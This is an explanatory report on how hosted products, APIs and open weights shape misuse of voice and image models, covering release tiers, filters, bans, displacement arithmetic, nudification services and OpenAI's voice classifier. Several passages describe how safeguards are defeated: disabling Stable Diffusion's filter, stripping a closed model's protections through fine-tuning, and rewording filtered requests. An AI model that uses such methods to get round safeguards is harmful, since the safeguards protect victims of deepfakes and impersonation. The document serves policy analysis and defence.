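# Direct and indirect access to generative models: what restricting a model to a product does to misuse

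## The routes by which a user reaches a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from many examples to produce new text, pictures, video or sound. The output is usually called synthetic media, a term that *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) applies to the generation and manipulation of "increasingly realistic audio, video, images, and text". Much of it is harmless. Voice models narrate long texts and answer telephones, though a fraudster can also use one to imitate a relative. Image models can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people generated without their consent. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something that never happened.

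People can reach the same generative model directly or indirectly, and direct access gives them much more control over it. With direct access, a user can enter any input and receive the raw output, either by downloading the model or through a lightly restricted interface to a remote server. Indirect access goes through a product that fixes or filters the inputs, the outputs, or both. For example, an app might let users choose only from options on the screen and show them a result only if it passes the company's filters.

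A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the two terms because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. A hosted model stays on a provider's servers, where the provider can filter requests, log them and block users.

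People who hold a model's weights usually add an adapter rather than retrain the whole model. An adapter is a small file (often called a LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) that tunes the model to a person, a style or a type of content. Adapters take little time and computing power to make. In *Alania-2*, a paper on a Turkish text-to-speech model, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) trained one for a single speaker's voice in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Model libraries such as Hugging Face and Civitai let people publish and download models and adapters. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technology behind AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, treats such platforms as central to the development of the open models that deepfake makers use.

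A user reaches a hosted model through a pipeline that handles sign-in, input checks, generation, output checks, labelling and logging. Alania-2's pipeline rewrites numbers and abbreviations as spoken words, cuts the text into pieces of at most 140 characters, looks up the requested voice, generates the audio, tests most pieces before sending them and marks every response as AI-generated in its headers. A safeguard is any measure, in the model or around it, that is meant to stop harmful outputs. Many pipeline steps are not safeguards. Alania-2's tests, for example, maintain audio quality by rejecting pieces for silence, odd length, long pauses or wrong pitch.

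### From publishing models to lending them

In 2019 researchers mostly discussed misuse in terms of whether a laboratory should release its work or withhold it. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this choice was too crude, and split it into what a laboratory releases (a finished program, source code, trained weights, or only a paper), when, and to whom. They also distinguished the hazard of finished products, which help people with little skill or weak motives because they take no skill or effort to use, from that of models, code and data, which help people who already have some technical ability. Their example of a product was a website that instantly gave anyone a photorealistic face, more than a year after specialists could make such faces. They called the general pattern an access ratchet, meaning that once a capability has become easy to use and has proved worth using, it is hard to make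 it difficult to use again.

The same paper gives an early example of a product that narrows a capability. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to speak particular phrases rather than submit a recording of their choice, which made it harder to clone the voice of someone who had not agreed.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats a trained model as both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that they can use. Publishing the file gives away both. A developer who keeps the file on a server can offer the tool alone, which Shevlane calls structured access. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls, such as filters, vetting, rate limits and rules, determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those filters or building a copy without them. Modification controls take little extra work when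 the model is on a server, because the user has no copy to modify. They are hard to enforce on the user's own computer, and without them the use controls work only if the user chooses to leave them in place.

Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same effect by publishing a model with a piece missing. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code could then use the model without restriction, while the rest could not use it at all.

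Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks the options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. An API (application programming interface) lets a programmer's software send requests to the model. Moving towards the open end makes outside audits and research easier but control harder. Solaiman treats gating, which means withholding direct access from the general public either entirely or until a user passes vetting, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with several of these levels. Gating works best on hosted models, where the provider can withdraw permission. It is unreliable for downloads, because an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague. A planned delay can also fail, as it did in 2022, when Stability AI first opened its image model Stable Diffusion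 to users on a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, and the weights leaked 12 days after that opening.

### The access tiers

The table omits staged release, which concerns timing, and fully closed models, which have no outside users. Its upper rows follow Solaiman's scale and a similar list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The bottom row separates single-function products from general apps because a fixed function restricts users far more than a filter does.

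| Access tier | What the user controls | What the provider can see | What the provider can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Inputs, settings and outputs, the model itself, and any adapters or filters around it | Downloads from its own page; nothing of what people generate on their own machines | Future downloads from that page, but no copy that someone already has |
| Fine-tuning interface | Free inputs, plus the examples on which the provider trains a private version | The training examples, the requests, the outputs and the account | The account, the tuned version, or fine-tuning as a whole |
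| Raw API | Free inputs and some settings, sent from the user's own software | Requests, outputs, volume of use and the account | The account, a model version or a single capability |
| General chat or image app | The wording of a request and any uploads, within the app's filters | The same, including what its filters blocked | The account, or a feature for all users at once |
| Product with one fixed function | A choice among options, or a single upload | Every use, all of a kind that the provider chose in advance | The function or the whole product |

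The first three rows are generally direct access and the last two indirect, but the boundary is not sharp. An API resembles an app when the API has strict filters or the app has hardly any. The third column shows only what a provider could see, which may be more than it checks. Monitoring millions of queries a day costs money, and filters that block honest requests drive customers away.

The biggest difference between the top row and the rest is revocation. Microsoft published *VibeVoice-TTS*, a model that synthesizes conversations of up to 90 minutes, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the code after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). The removal closed one source but did not affect copies already downloaded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such removals are a real barrier to casual users,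 but motivated users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

In the fine-tuning row, the weights never leave the server, but the user changes how the model behaves and may also change its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed language model's protections through the provider's own fine-tuning interface. It adds that removing protections is far cheaper, and impossible to reverse, once the weights are public. By contrast, a provider that finds a corrupted version on its servers can delete it.

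### One voice model, four ways

PatientDesk AI, for example, offers its model Alania-2 at several levels of restriction and explains what safeguards apply at each.

They do not offer the weights. Their own use of VoxCPM2, a larger model with public weights, shows what such access allows. They generated more than 16,000 hours of Turkish speech with it on their own terms and trained a modified version of it. An impostor could use the same files just as freely, and only the person running the model could check that a speaker had consented. The same is true of another open model. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies public weights that can clone a voice, and urges whoever builds on them to consider watermarks and checks on the speaker's consent.

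The next route is what Saygili and colleagues call an instant clone. A customer uploads between 3 and 30 seconds of speech, states that the speaker has agreed, and can then have that voice read any text. The service stores the statement with the voice, but nobody checks it, and Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that it is the only safeguard against misuse. The route is indirect because the customer uses the model only through the service. But someone who wants to impersonate a particular person mainly needs to choose the recording and the words, and the service barely restricts either.

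The rules are much tighter for a professional clone, an adapter that copies a voice more closely. The speaker must read aloud a random sentence that expires after 15 minutes. Software confirms the words and compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. In a test on 13 consenting speakers, the comparison wrongly accepted 0.45% of 2,460 pairs of different people, or about eleven. It wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings, but with only 84 genuine pairs that is less than one pair, so it cannot be a plain count. The sample is small, but the design is sound in one respect, because it ties the ability to clone a voice to the one person with a right to it. However, someone who has already lost the ability to speak cannot read the sentence.

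The last route is through the built-in voices. The paper describes an October 2026 release with two of them. They are artificial and belong to no real person, so a customer cannot make them sound like a chosen victim, though the customer can still have them read out a lie.

The four routes differ in one input, the voice, and the opportunity for impersonation shrinks as the provider takes control of it. The step that matters most is between the two kinds of cloning, which both run on the same company's servers, rather than between download and product.

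The downloadable version of a model can also do less than the hosted one. The French company Mistral launched a voice model in March 2026, and Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) advertises that it can adapt to a new voice from as little as three seconds of audio. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the page that accompanies the downloadable weights, lists 20 preset voices and sends anyone who wants a custom one to the company's platform. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, says that the public files lack the encoder, which converts a reference recording into a form the model can use. Microsoft similarly held back code from DialoGPT, but a trained component is presumably harder to replace. Caution may not be the only motive. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* points out that the licence also bars commercial use of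 the weights, and Mistral sells that use through its API. Because cloning now happens on Mistral's platform, the company can monitor it and switch it off.

### Whose pipeline it is

People can misuse generative models through products as well as through downloads, as nudification tools show. These are apps or sites built to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. They are as indirect a route to a model as any, since the customer only uploads a picture and receives one back. Bernard (2025) describes apps that let unskilled users do this quickly and cheaply, often from a single photo of the victim's face.

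Apps and websites where users upload images usually run on a model that someone else built. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 such services built on open-source models for people without technical skills, and Fortune (2023) had already linked the apps' growing popularity to the release of several open-source image generators. The services operate like ordinary businesses. An article from USENIX, the computing association, found that they had customer support, web analytics and commissions of up to 50% for bringing in new customers. Some also sell an API, which buyers can use to open another site. The publication Indicator reviewed 85 of the websites by hand and found that they ran on mainstream internet infrastructure.

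A nudification tool belongs in the bottom row of the table of access tiers. It has one fixed function and gives its user few choices, and its operator can see each upload and close any account. These restrictions don't protect the person in the photograph, because the tool's one function is itself harmful. A pipeline's effect on misuse depends on its operator, who can use it to refuse abusive requests or to sell abuse to customers without requiring them to learn how a model works.

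In the simplest of three arrangements, the developer of a model runs its own pipeline and is responsible for both. In the second, an outside company builds an app on a hosted model. The model's provider sets rules for the app maker, which sets rules for its users. Shevlane's example is OpenAI's early language model GPT-3. Outside developers needed approval for their applications, and OpenAI could read the prompts those applications sent. A developer who had promised a tutor that answers only mathematics questions could lose access for letting it drift into open conversation. In the third arrangement, an outside company builds on open weights, so the model's developer does not see the requests and has no account to close. Pressure on the app maker has to come from web hosts, payment companies, app stores or the police instead.

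Some people also use open weights without such a company. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found people making abusive images both with commercial tools and with open-source pipelines. The two groups probably differ a good deal in size, for a reason Solaiman discussed again in 2025.

The 2023 scale describes what a developer makes available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that people also need to be able to use what has been released. It divides this into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and skill) and utility (whether the model does what the person needs, for instance in the right language). Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, was free to download, but running it locally took at least eight specialist processors, at a cost of $200,000 or more. People with no technical background, including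 malicious ones, could meanwhile use a closed model through a text box. In a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked the audience at an AI event who had used a language model through an app and who had hosted one themselves in Python. Far fewer people raised their hands for Python.

Solaiman works for Hugging Face, which has an interest in showing that open weights are only part of the danger, but the argument fits nudification well. *Beyond Release* gives the example of deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on an image model and let people who could never have run the model make NCII with it. The original release gave direct access to people with the skill to use it, and the app then gave everyone else indirect access without any of the safeguards a cautious provider would have added.

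Cost is also a much smaller obstacle for synthetic media than the example of Llama suggests. Mistral's voice model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. With hardware that modest, most people's main obstacle to using an open voice or image model directly is the skill and patience it takes, and a third party's app removes the need for both. The marginal risk of a release (the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible) therefore depends partly on who is likely to build an interface for the model.

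## The theoretical case for and against a restricted pipeline

A company that runs a model behind its own pipeline can narrow the inputs, check the outputs, tie use to an account, keep logs, cut off a user, and repair a fault for everyone at once. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. The case for a restricted pipeline is that the controls stop some people from abusing the model, and the case against it is that anyone they stop can use another model instead.

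### What each control can stop

Limiting what users can input can be the strictest control, because nobody can misuse an option that a product does not offer. Shevlane describes a Google service that recognises only the faces of a particular set of celebrities. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest a similar limit for synthetic media, where a system could generate only particular faces. Someone who wanted a fake picture of a neighbour would have to find another tool, however skilled they were. Few products can be this narrow, though, since most customers want to type or upload something of their own.

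Most products therefore filter free-form inputs, but filters block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, report that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image model, refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They add that a filter on words might block a swimmer's "breast stroke" but allow a violent scene described in innocent terms. Such a filter stops people who ask plainly for what they want, probably including most beginners, but not someone prepared to keep rewording a request.

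A check on the output catches some of those people because it examines the finished picture rather than the request. But a nude image of an adult who consented to it may look just like one of an adult who did not, so a provider has to refuse both or accept some abuse. Output checks work much better on a server because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, detection is most effective when few people know its details. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images in 2022, but anyone who downloaded the model could trivially disable it, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

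An account links a request to a person. OpenAI required DALL-E 2's users to register, verify an email address and state what they intended to do. Registration is most likely to deter people with something to lose, such as a pupil who knows that the school or the police could trace a picture. It hardly affects someone who uses a throwaway address. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking users' identities as banks do and comparing them against lists of known scammers. These checks would be harder to evade, but honest users would also have to reveal their identity.

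Logs let a provider judge a user's behaviour over time. A hundred attempts at the edge of the rules are stronger evidence of misuse than one suggestive picture, and Anderljung and Hazell expect filters to become more accurate if providers look at many outputs together. Logs can also help the police trace an image to an account. They do not prevent the first abusive image, and they show no pattern when someone makes a single picture and leaves.

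Use of a model can sometimes still be logged after its weights are published. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between open models that people run on their own machines, on general cloud services, and on platforms dedicated to hosting models. The developer sees none of this use by default. But the operator of a dedicated platform knows which models it is running, and a developer could work with the operator to monitor their use.

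Cutting off a user works best against people who need a lot of output. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models a propagandist who has a language model draft tweets and pays workers to check them. If three in four drafts are usable, unrestricted access to the model saves the propagandist more than $3 million over ten million tweets. If the provider monitors the model, a worker spends between half an hour and two hours after each detection opening a new account and starting again, which costs the propagandist $6.84 on average. Musser found that bans make almost no difference if the provider detects fewer than about one output in 1,000. Bans impose real costs at detection rates between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and at one in ten it is cheaper to have people write the tweets.

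These detection rates are far less threatening to someone who wants five fake pictures of one person. If the provider detects one image in 100, the chance that it detects any of the five is about 5%. If it detects one in ten, the chance is about 41%. The lost time also matters less to a person who never needs the account again. Bans are therefore a much better defence against bulk propaganda than against NCII, where a single image can do serious harm.

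The last control is the ability to fix problems after release. OpenAI kept updating DALL-E 2 on its servers as problems came to light, and every user got each fix whether they wanted it or not. This stops people who rely on tricks copied from a forum, but not people who can find new ones. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a better version but can't make anyone switch to it. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for a later version of Stable Diffusion, but people who wanted such images could keep using the earlier one. A drawback of hosting is that a provider that loosens a filter loosens it for all users on the same day.

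DALL-E 2 combined most of these controls. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make NCII of particular people. That is encouraging, though it does not show how many people gave up trying. Within months of DALL-E 2's release, anyone whose requests were refused could turn to Stable Diffusion, which was easier to abuse.

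### When a filter is worth its mistakes

All of these controls also hinder honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from honest use. The targetedness ratio compares how strongly a measure affects misuse with how strongly it affects honest use.

Suppose that a product receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them abusive, and that its filter stops 80% of the abusive requests and 2% of the honest ones. It blocks 80 abusive requests and 198 honest ones. Most of the blocked requests are honest, as Anderljung and Hazell expect of filters on image prompts. The filter is still worth having if an abusive picture does more than about two and a half times as much harm as an honest picture does good. NCII easily meets that condition. Restricting a nudification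 tool is even easier to justify because it has almost no honest uses, and Anderljung and Hazell think that some such capabilities should not exist.

Anderljung and Hazell nonetheless consider restrictions on what a model can do blunt, because a provider usually has to decide before anyone has used the output, whereas a social media platform or a court can see what a person did with it. They would restrict capabilities mainly where later measures are insufficient, where the harm is large, or where a restriction barely affects honest use. Watermarks are one such light restriction. They can help a platform recognise a picture afterwards without stopping anyone from making it.

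The example also assumes that people give up when the filter blocks their requests. If many of them go elsewhere, the filter prevents less harm but still inconveniences just as many honest users.

### Access limits for apps built on a model

A provider that rents out a model through an API also has to decide what app makers may do with it. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, considered this for language models and covert propaganda, drawing on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They list five limits that a provider could impose:

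- Applicants state a purpose, and lose access if they stray too far from it, as under OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3.
- API customers may not build apps that let other people enter arbitrary text.
- Only trusted institutions get access, as Huawei seems at first to have planned for its language model PanGu-α.
- The provider caps each user's output, or reviews unusually heavy users.
- The provider refuses certain kinds of input, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

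The ban on arbitrary text is meant to close a gap in how providers vet customers. A provider may check an app maker carefully, but if the app passes on whatever its users type, those users have nearly direct access without being checked. Under the ban, an app could offer its users a menu or a narrow form but not an open text box. This would stop people who cannot get an API account and go through a careless app instead. It would not stop an app maker who lies about the app's purpose, or one who runs open weights and needs no permission. It would also rule out all general-purpose chatbots from outside companies, including harmless ones.

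The ban would need rewriting for image models. A nudification tool needs no text box, because its input can be any photograph the user chooses. An equivalent rule would have to forbid apps from passing arbitrary pictures of people to the model, which would also apply to ordinary photo editors.

Goldstein and colleagues say that all five limits depend on enough providers adopting them, because otherwise propagandists will move to a provider with looser rules. Each provider would be better off if all of them were strict, but each can win customers by being laxer than the rest. Strict vetting is also expensive, especially if people have to review applications and hear appeals. OpenAI's record suggests how strong the commercial pressure is. Musser notes that the company dropped its waiting list for GPT-3 about eighteen months after announcing the model, and the one for DALL-E 2 after only five.

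Goldstein and colleagues think that industry standards or regulation could still keep providers to the same limits, and note that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 had begun to agree on guidelines. But an agreement among providers does not bind people who publish weights. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, in which a group that ignores an agreement to hold back can gain an advantage over those who follow it. The limits are therefore most useful while hosted models are clearly better than anything people can download.

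### Marginal risk, applied to intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for working out the marginal risk of publishing a model. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the misusers are and what resources they have. The analyst next describes the risk that exists without open models, and then the existing defences against it. After these three steps, the analyst can look for evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

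Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to NCII. The misusers are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of people they know as well as of public figures. Before open image models existed, people had long used Photoshop for this, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Defences against creating the images were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely. Defences against distributing them were stronger, since platforms could remove images and a non-profit, Stop NCII, coordinated removals between platforms.

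Open models made the problem of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) worse in two ways. A user could tune one to produce sexual images of a specific person, and once someone shared the tuned model, people with no expertise could use it. Providers of hosted image models could enforce safeguards against this, but users of open models could easily get round any safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk for NCII. The group includes people from Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all have a stake in openness, so it had no obvious reason to want this conclusion.

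They reached the opposite conclusion about software that automatically finds security flaws. They judged its marginal risk low as of early 2024, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They also found the analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse. The danger of open weights has to be argued separately for each kind of abuse.

Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of new defences against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) gives some support to both sides of the argument over gating. Many image models can run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and they thought it generally infeasible to stop these models from spreading. They considered it feasible and justified to act against models tuned specifically for NCII, and against the images themselves. They stress, as a source of uncertainty, that people will go on misusing models that are already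 public, even if every future model has robust safeguards.

The answer also depends on the point of comparison. Kapoor and colleagues say an analyst can compare an open release with the tools already in circulation or with a restricted release of the same model. They warn against assuming the restricted version is safe, because hosted safeguards also fail. Comparing each successive release with existing tools has a weakness, because each new model may add only a little to what the previous ones made possible. Each developer can then truthfully call its own contribution small even as the total grows.

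Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh the risks of openness against the benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Reducing NCII would also require developers, model libraries and social media platforms to act together, which the framework does not ensure.

### How many acts a gate prevents

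A simple formula shows how the effect of a gate depends on what people do after it stops them. It is an illustration made for this purpose, not a result from the literature, and its numbers are invented:

Acts prevented = N × s × b × (1 − d)

N is the number of abusive acts people set out to commit, and s is the share of those they attempt through the gated product. The product blocks a share b of these attempts. Displacement, d, is the share of blocked acts that people carry out by another route.

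Suppose N is 10,000, s is 0.4 and b is 0.8. People then make 4,000 attempts through the product, which blocks 3,200 of them. The same filter prevents 2,400 acts if a quarter of the blocked acts move elsewhere, but only 320 if nine tenths do.

With displacement at 0.9, even a perfect filter would raise the total only from 320 to 400. Reducing displacement to 0.8 would double the total from 320 to 640 without any improvement to the filter. A provider whose blocked users can easily go elsewhere would therefore do more good by helping to close the other routes than by perfecting its filter. High displacement also makes it harder to justify a filter's mistakes. The filter in the earlier example blocked 80 abusive requests and 198 honest ones, so it was justified only if the harm from an abusive picture was at least about 2.5 times the good from an honest one. If nine in ten of the blocked abusers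 succeed elsewhere, the harm has to be about 25 times the good.

The total also needs a deduction for acts that occur only because the product made them easy. Some people who would never have looked for a way to make an abusive image try a request in an image app they already have open and find that it works. N excludes these acts because these people had not set out to commit them. If there are 500 such acts, the product prevents a net 1,900 acts when displacement is 0.25. When displacement is 0.9, there are 180 more acts than if the product had never existed. A popular product can therefore increase the total amount of abuse even if its filter blocks most attempts.

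The formula uses one number for displacement, but some people are more likely than others to go elsewhere. Suppose a product blocks 90 casual users, who each wanted one picture, and ten committed users, who each wanted 50. If all the casual users give up and all the committed ones go elsewhere, the restriction has stopped 90% of the people but only 15% of the pictures. Which figure matters more depends on how the pictures are spread across victims. The 90 pictures could show 90 different classmates, while each committed user may be making many pictures of the same person. Displacement can also make the misuse worse, since the person may end up using a tool with no filters or logs.

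### Is gating pointless once one open model exists?

The main argument against gating is that it will displace almost all misuse rather than prevent it. A capable open model already exists, nobody can recall it, and it costs little to run. Anyone blocked by a hosted product can use the open model instead, so restrictions inconvenience honest users and leave the amount of abuse roughly unchanged. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it.

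Musser's model gives the argument a precise form. Let p₁ be the share of a hosted model's outputs that a propagandist can use, and p₂ the same share for an open model. The propagandist stays with the monitored model as long as

P × λ < c × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

where P is the cost of each detection, λ is the chance of detection per output, and c is the cost of generating and reviewing one output. The right-hand side is the saving from using the better model. If the open model yields half as many usable outputs as the hosted one, the propagandist will put up with monitoring costs as high as c. If it yields 90% as many, they will put up with only about 11% of c before switching.

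When propagandists can switch to an open model, monitoring a restricted one still raises their costs, but by much less. Musser estimates that without an open alternative, the best possible monitoring could cost a propagandist between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million over ten million tweets. If an open model performs 90% as well, and both models produce usable text more than half the time, the figure falls below $250,000.

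In this part of the model, however, Musser treats the cost of setting up an open model as negligible. That is reasonable for an organisation producing ten million tweets, but much less so for a teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate, has never run a model and may lose interest after half an hour. Kamachee and colleagues reply that many people who make NCII are minors with little technical skill, and that extra effort will put off a good number of them even though a determined person can still succeed.

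They add reasons that go beyond effort. Safeguards prevent people from producing sexual images by accident. They also keep abusive uses from becoming normal and make it easier for the law to single out people who deliberately get round them. The first major developers' choices also have lasting effects. LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions from the web, appeared in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had used the original to train models that are still in common use, including Stable Diffusion.

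These are mostly reasons to expect an effect, and they give no estimate of its size. As evidence that friction works, Kamachee and colleagues cite research on online piracy, where determined users can also nearly always find what they want. They report Smith's (2023) finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, and research showing that people pirate less when search engines rank pirate sites lower. Smith's *Using Search Results to Fight Piracy* also describes experiments in which the information people saw influenced whether they chose legal or pirated content.

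*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) is the most useful piracy study for this question because it compares weak and strong versions of the same measure. British courts ordered internet providers to block one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The blocks made the material harder to reach but did not remove it from the internet. Because they covered nearly the whole country at once, Danaher and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, because they expected a block to affect heavy users most.

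Blocking only The Pirate Bay did not increase legal viewing. Its users switched to other pirate sites or used VPNs to get round the block. After the blocks of 19 and 53 sites, affected users pirated less and used paid streaming services between 7% and 12% more. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of switching. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses many has to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk malicious software. They also suggest that a large block may make enforcement seem more serious.

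Their review of earlier research fits this pattern. Two studies each found no fall in piracy after authorities cut off a single leading site that directed users to material stored elsewhere. In one case, new sites replaced it. Studies of Megaupload, which stored the pirated files itself, found that its closure increased legal sales of major films.

Applied to generative models, the British results partly support both sides. They suggest that if one company restricts access while alternatives are easy to find, the restriction will mostly send people to those alternatives, as the cat-out-of-the-bag argument predicts. They also suggest that many restrictions together can reduce abuse even while the open model remains available, which is close to Goldstein and colleagues' condition that enough providers must join in. For NCII, the alternatives include nudification tools as well as open weights,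 so even a teenager who has never run a model may find an alternative quickly.

The comparison has limits. A frustrated pirate can pay for the same film, but there is no legal way to get a fake nude of a person who has not agreed to it. Without a substitute, some people will give up and others may search harder, and the piracy studies cannot show how many would do each. Piracy is also a habit that a block interrupts repeatedly, whereas someone who has installed an image model once can use it indefinitely. Finally, a rise of 7% to 12% in legal viewing does not measure displacement, so it cannot give a value for d.

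### How much time a gate buys

Even if restricting access to a model cannot prevent misuse for ever, it may delay it long enough to matter. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that slowing the spread of a technology could give society time to build defences, even if nobody can stop the spread. The value of the delay then depends on how quickly open models catch up and on what people do in the meantime.

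In the best-documented example, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 behind its pipeline in April 2022, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion only about four months later, in August. Defences tend to take longer than that. Researchers took 21 months to find the CSAM in LAION-5B, and a cleaned version appeared eight months later.

Nobody seems to have published a current estimate of how far open image and video models lag behind hosted ones. Such an estimate would need careful reading, because overall quality matters to a film studio, but a person who wants to humiliate someone needs only a picture that others will believe. Once an open model can produce that, further improvements in hosted models don't make restricting access to them any more useful against this kind of abuse. Open image models reached that point in 2022, with Stable Diffusion and the tools that people built around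 it. Open video models took longer, but Kamachee and colleagues found that by 2025 a small number of open models had become the dominant tools for making realistic sexual deepfakes.

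## Hosted products: developers' reports and outside tests

A hosted model's head start over open ones matters only if its restrictions stop people from abusing it in the meantime. In the formula for acts prevented, b was the share of abusive attempts that a product blocks. Developers occasionally publish figures relevant to b, and outside groups try to misuse products and record how often they succeed. The published reports come mostly from companies that take misuse seriously, and outside testers often choose products in which they expect problems, so neither source represents the whole market.

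### A voice model limited to preset voices

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, takes in text, sound and pictures and can answer in speech. It can also imitate a voice from a short recording. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's risks, lists fraud and false information among the dangers of this ability. OpenAI therefore limited ChatGPT to preset voices that it had created with voice actors.

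Two measures keep the model to those voices. OpenAI trained it on examples in which the correct answer always used the voice chosen at the start of the conversation. A separate program, called a classifier, checks the speech as the model generates it and cuts it off if the speaker doesn't match the chosen voice. OpenAI needed this second measure even for honest users, because the model occasionally imitated the person it was talking to unintentionally. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes a test in which the model shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice like the tester's.

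OpenAI tested the classifier on speech in its other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on recordings of people. The classifier caught every clip that OpenAI counted as a meaningful deviation, both in English and in other languages (a recall of 1.0). About one in 25 of its alarms was false in English (a precision of 0.96), and about one in 20 in other languages (0.95).

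OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. That is plausible, but the figures are less informative than they look because OpenAI ran the test itself and did not publish the number of clips. A classifier that misses nothing in 300 clips could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, and with fewer clips the true rate could be even higher.

The precision figure also doesn't show what share of normal conversations the classifier interrupts, because that depends on how many of the test clips contained a wrong voice. If half the clips did, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier stopped about 4% of the normal ones. If one in ten did, it would have stopped less than 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier may cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

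Even so, this is one of the easier safeguards to get right, much easier than a filter for intimate images. The classifier only has to compare a voice with the one the user selected. It doesn't have to identify who else might be speaking, or determine whether that person agreed or what the user intends.

The restriction has loosened since 2024, though much less for real people's voices than for invented ones. Under OpenAI's current rules, any API customer can create a new voice by describing traits such as its accent, pitch and texture. The rules forbid children's voices and descriptions that ask for an imitation of a named person. A description is also a poor way to copy someone's voice, because it captures much less than a recording does.

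OpenAI lets only eligible customers copy a voice from a recording, and they must apply through its sales team. The speaker must record a set consent sentence in one of 16 languages, and the service rejects the request if the voice sample comes from someone else. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. A fraudster would therefore have to pass both a business application and a technical check, which takes much more effort than signing up on a website with an email address.

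OpenAI has not published a detection rate for its newer voice models to compare with the one from 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the models that now power ChatGPT's voice feature. Testers tried to misuse these models without the product's surrounding checks, and found that the models followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default. This is good news if it holds up, because a model that doesn't imitate people relies less on a classifier to catch it. But the card doesn't report how many attempts the testers made or how many failed.

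The same card gives scores on other kinds of harmful conversation, including real ones that users had agreed to share. OpenAI chose these examples because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns that the scores do not reflect how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI also writes that its monitoring lets it measure how common abuse is. The card does not include that figure, which would be more useful than any score on difficult examples for estimating how restricting a model to a product affects misuse.

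Since 31 July 2026 OpenAI has also put a hidden watermark in supported audio from these models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a public tool that can detect the watermark. A journalist or a bank could use the tool to check a suspicious recording.

### Checking that a person agreed

A customer who wants a copy of their own voice or face can't get one from preset voices. Companies that sell such copies usually ask the person being copied for consent, but their checks vary considerably in what they establish.

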